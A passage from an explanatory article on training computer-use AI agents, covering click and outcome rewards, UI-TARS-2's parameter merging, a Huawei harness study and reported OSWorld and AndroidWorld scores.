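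This is a good reason to train clicking and single steps first and whole tasks later. UI-Venus-1.5 follows this order, training offline first and then live. The two rewards also need different data. A click reward requires a box around the right element. A recorded screen can supply one, but a live attempt may reach screens that nobody has annotated.

Hu and colleagues describe a wider move towards composite rewards, which combine rules with model judges and learned reward models. The training process they outline includes rewards for task completion, grounding accuracy and the quality of intermediate reasoning. Another option is to divide the work between models, as GTA1 does with its separate planner.

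UI-TARS-2 combines different kinds of training without putting them all in one run. ByteDance trains separate versions on browsing, general web tasks, games and other work, all from the same supervised model, then averages their parameters:

merged parameters = α₁ × version 1 + α₂ × version 2 + …

The weights α add up to 1. ByteDance reports that the merged agent does almost as well in each area as the best specialised version. Merging avoids balancing rewards from very different tasks during training, which the company found unstable and expensive.

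### How well the best agents do

On desktop tasks, the leading agents are far ahead of the small models in these experiments. When OSWorld was released, the best model completed 12.2% of its tasks, compared with 72.4% for people. In June, R&D World (2026) listed developers' own scores of 85.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version with 361 tasks in the latest tests.

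*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), from a team at Huawei, reports a score of 93.5% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The highest leaderboard entry it lists scored 90.2%, and Anthropic's own agent for Opus 5 scored 83.4%. The Huawei team improved the harness, the software that gives the model its information and carries out its actions, without training the model.

The harness helps with some of the problems that researchers try to solve with rewards. It checks the relevant files and apps before starting, reminds the model about unsaved work, and returns a new screenshot of the window after each successful click or key press. If an action keeps failing in the same way, the harness suggests a different approach after three failures and blocks the action after six.

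On 93 multi-app tasks, removing the reminders and repeated-failure checks and keeping only the latest screenshot lowered the score by 6.6 points. Keeping every screenshot instead lowered it by 5.5 points. Both tests changed several things at once, so they don't measure recovery by itself. Removing the checks after each action lost two tasks out of 49, but the team didn't trace either loss to a missing check.

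The 93.5% also reflects more than screen use, because the agent can read files and run shell commands, which don't count towards its limit of 100 GUI actions. The team wrote most of its working rules after seeing particular failures. If those failures came from the benchmark's tasks, the harness may have been fitted to the benchmark.

Scores on AndroidWorld are lower, though they come from different models. UI-TARS-2 reached 73.3% in September 2025, and GUI-SD-v2, with only 8 billion parameters, reached 67.2% a year later.

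A leading model's score is not evidence for or against any particular reward if its developers don't say which rewards they used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports better computer use than in Opus 4.8, but the improvement could come from click rewards, outcome rewards, supervised examples or a generally stronger model. ByteDance's description of UI-TARS-2 is more useful here because it specifies the reward for each kind of task.
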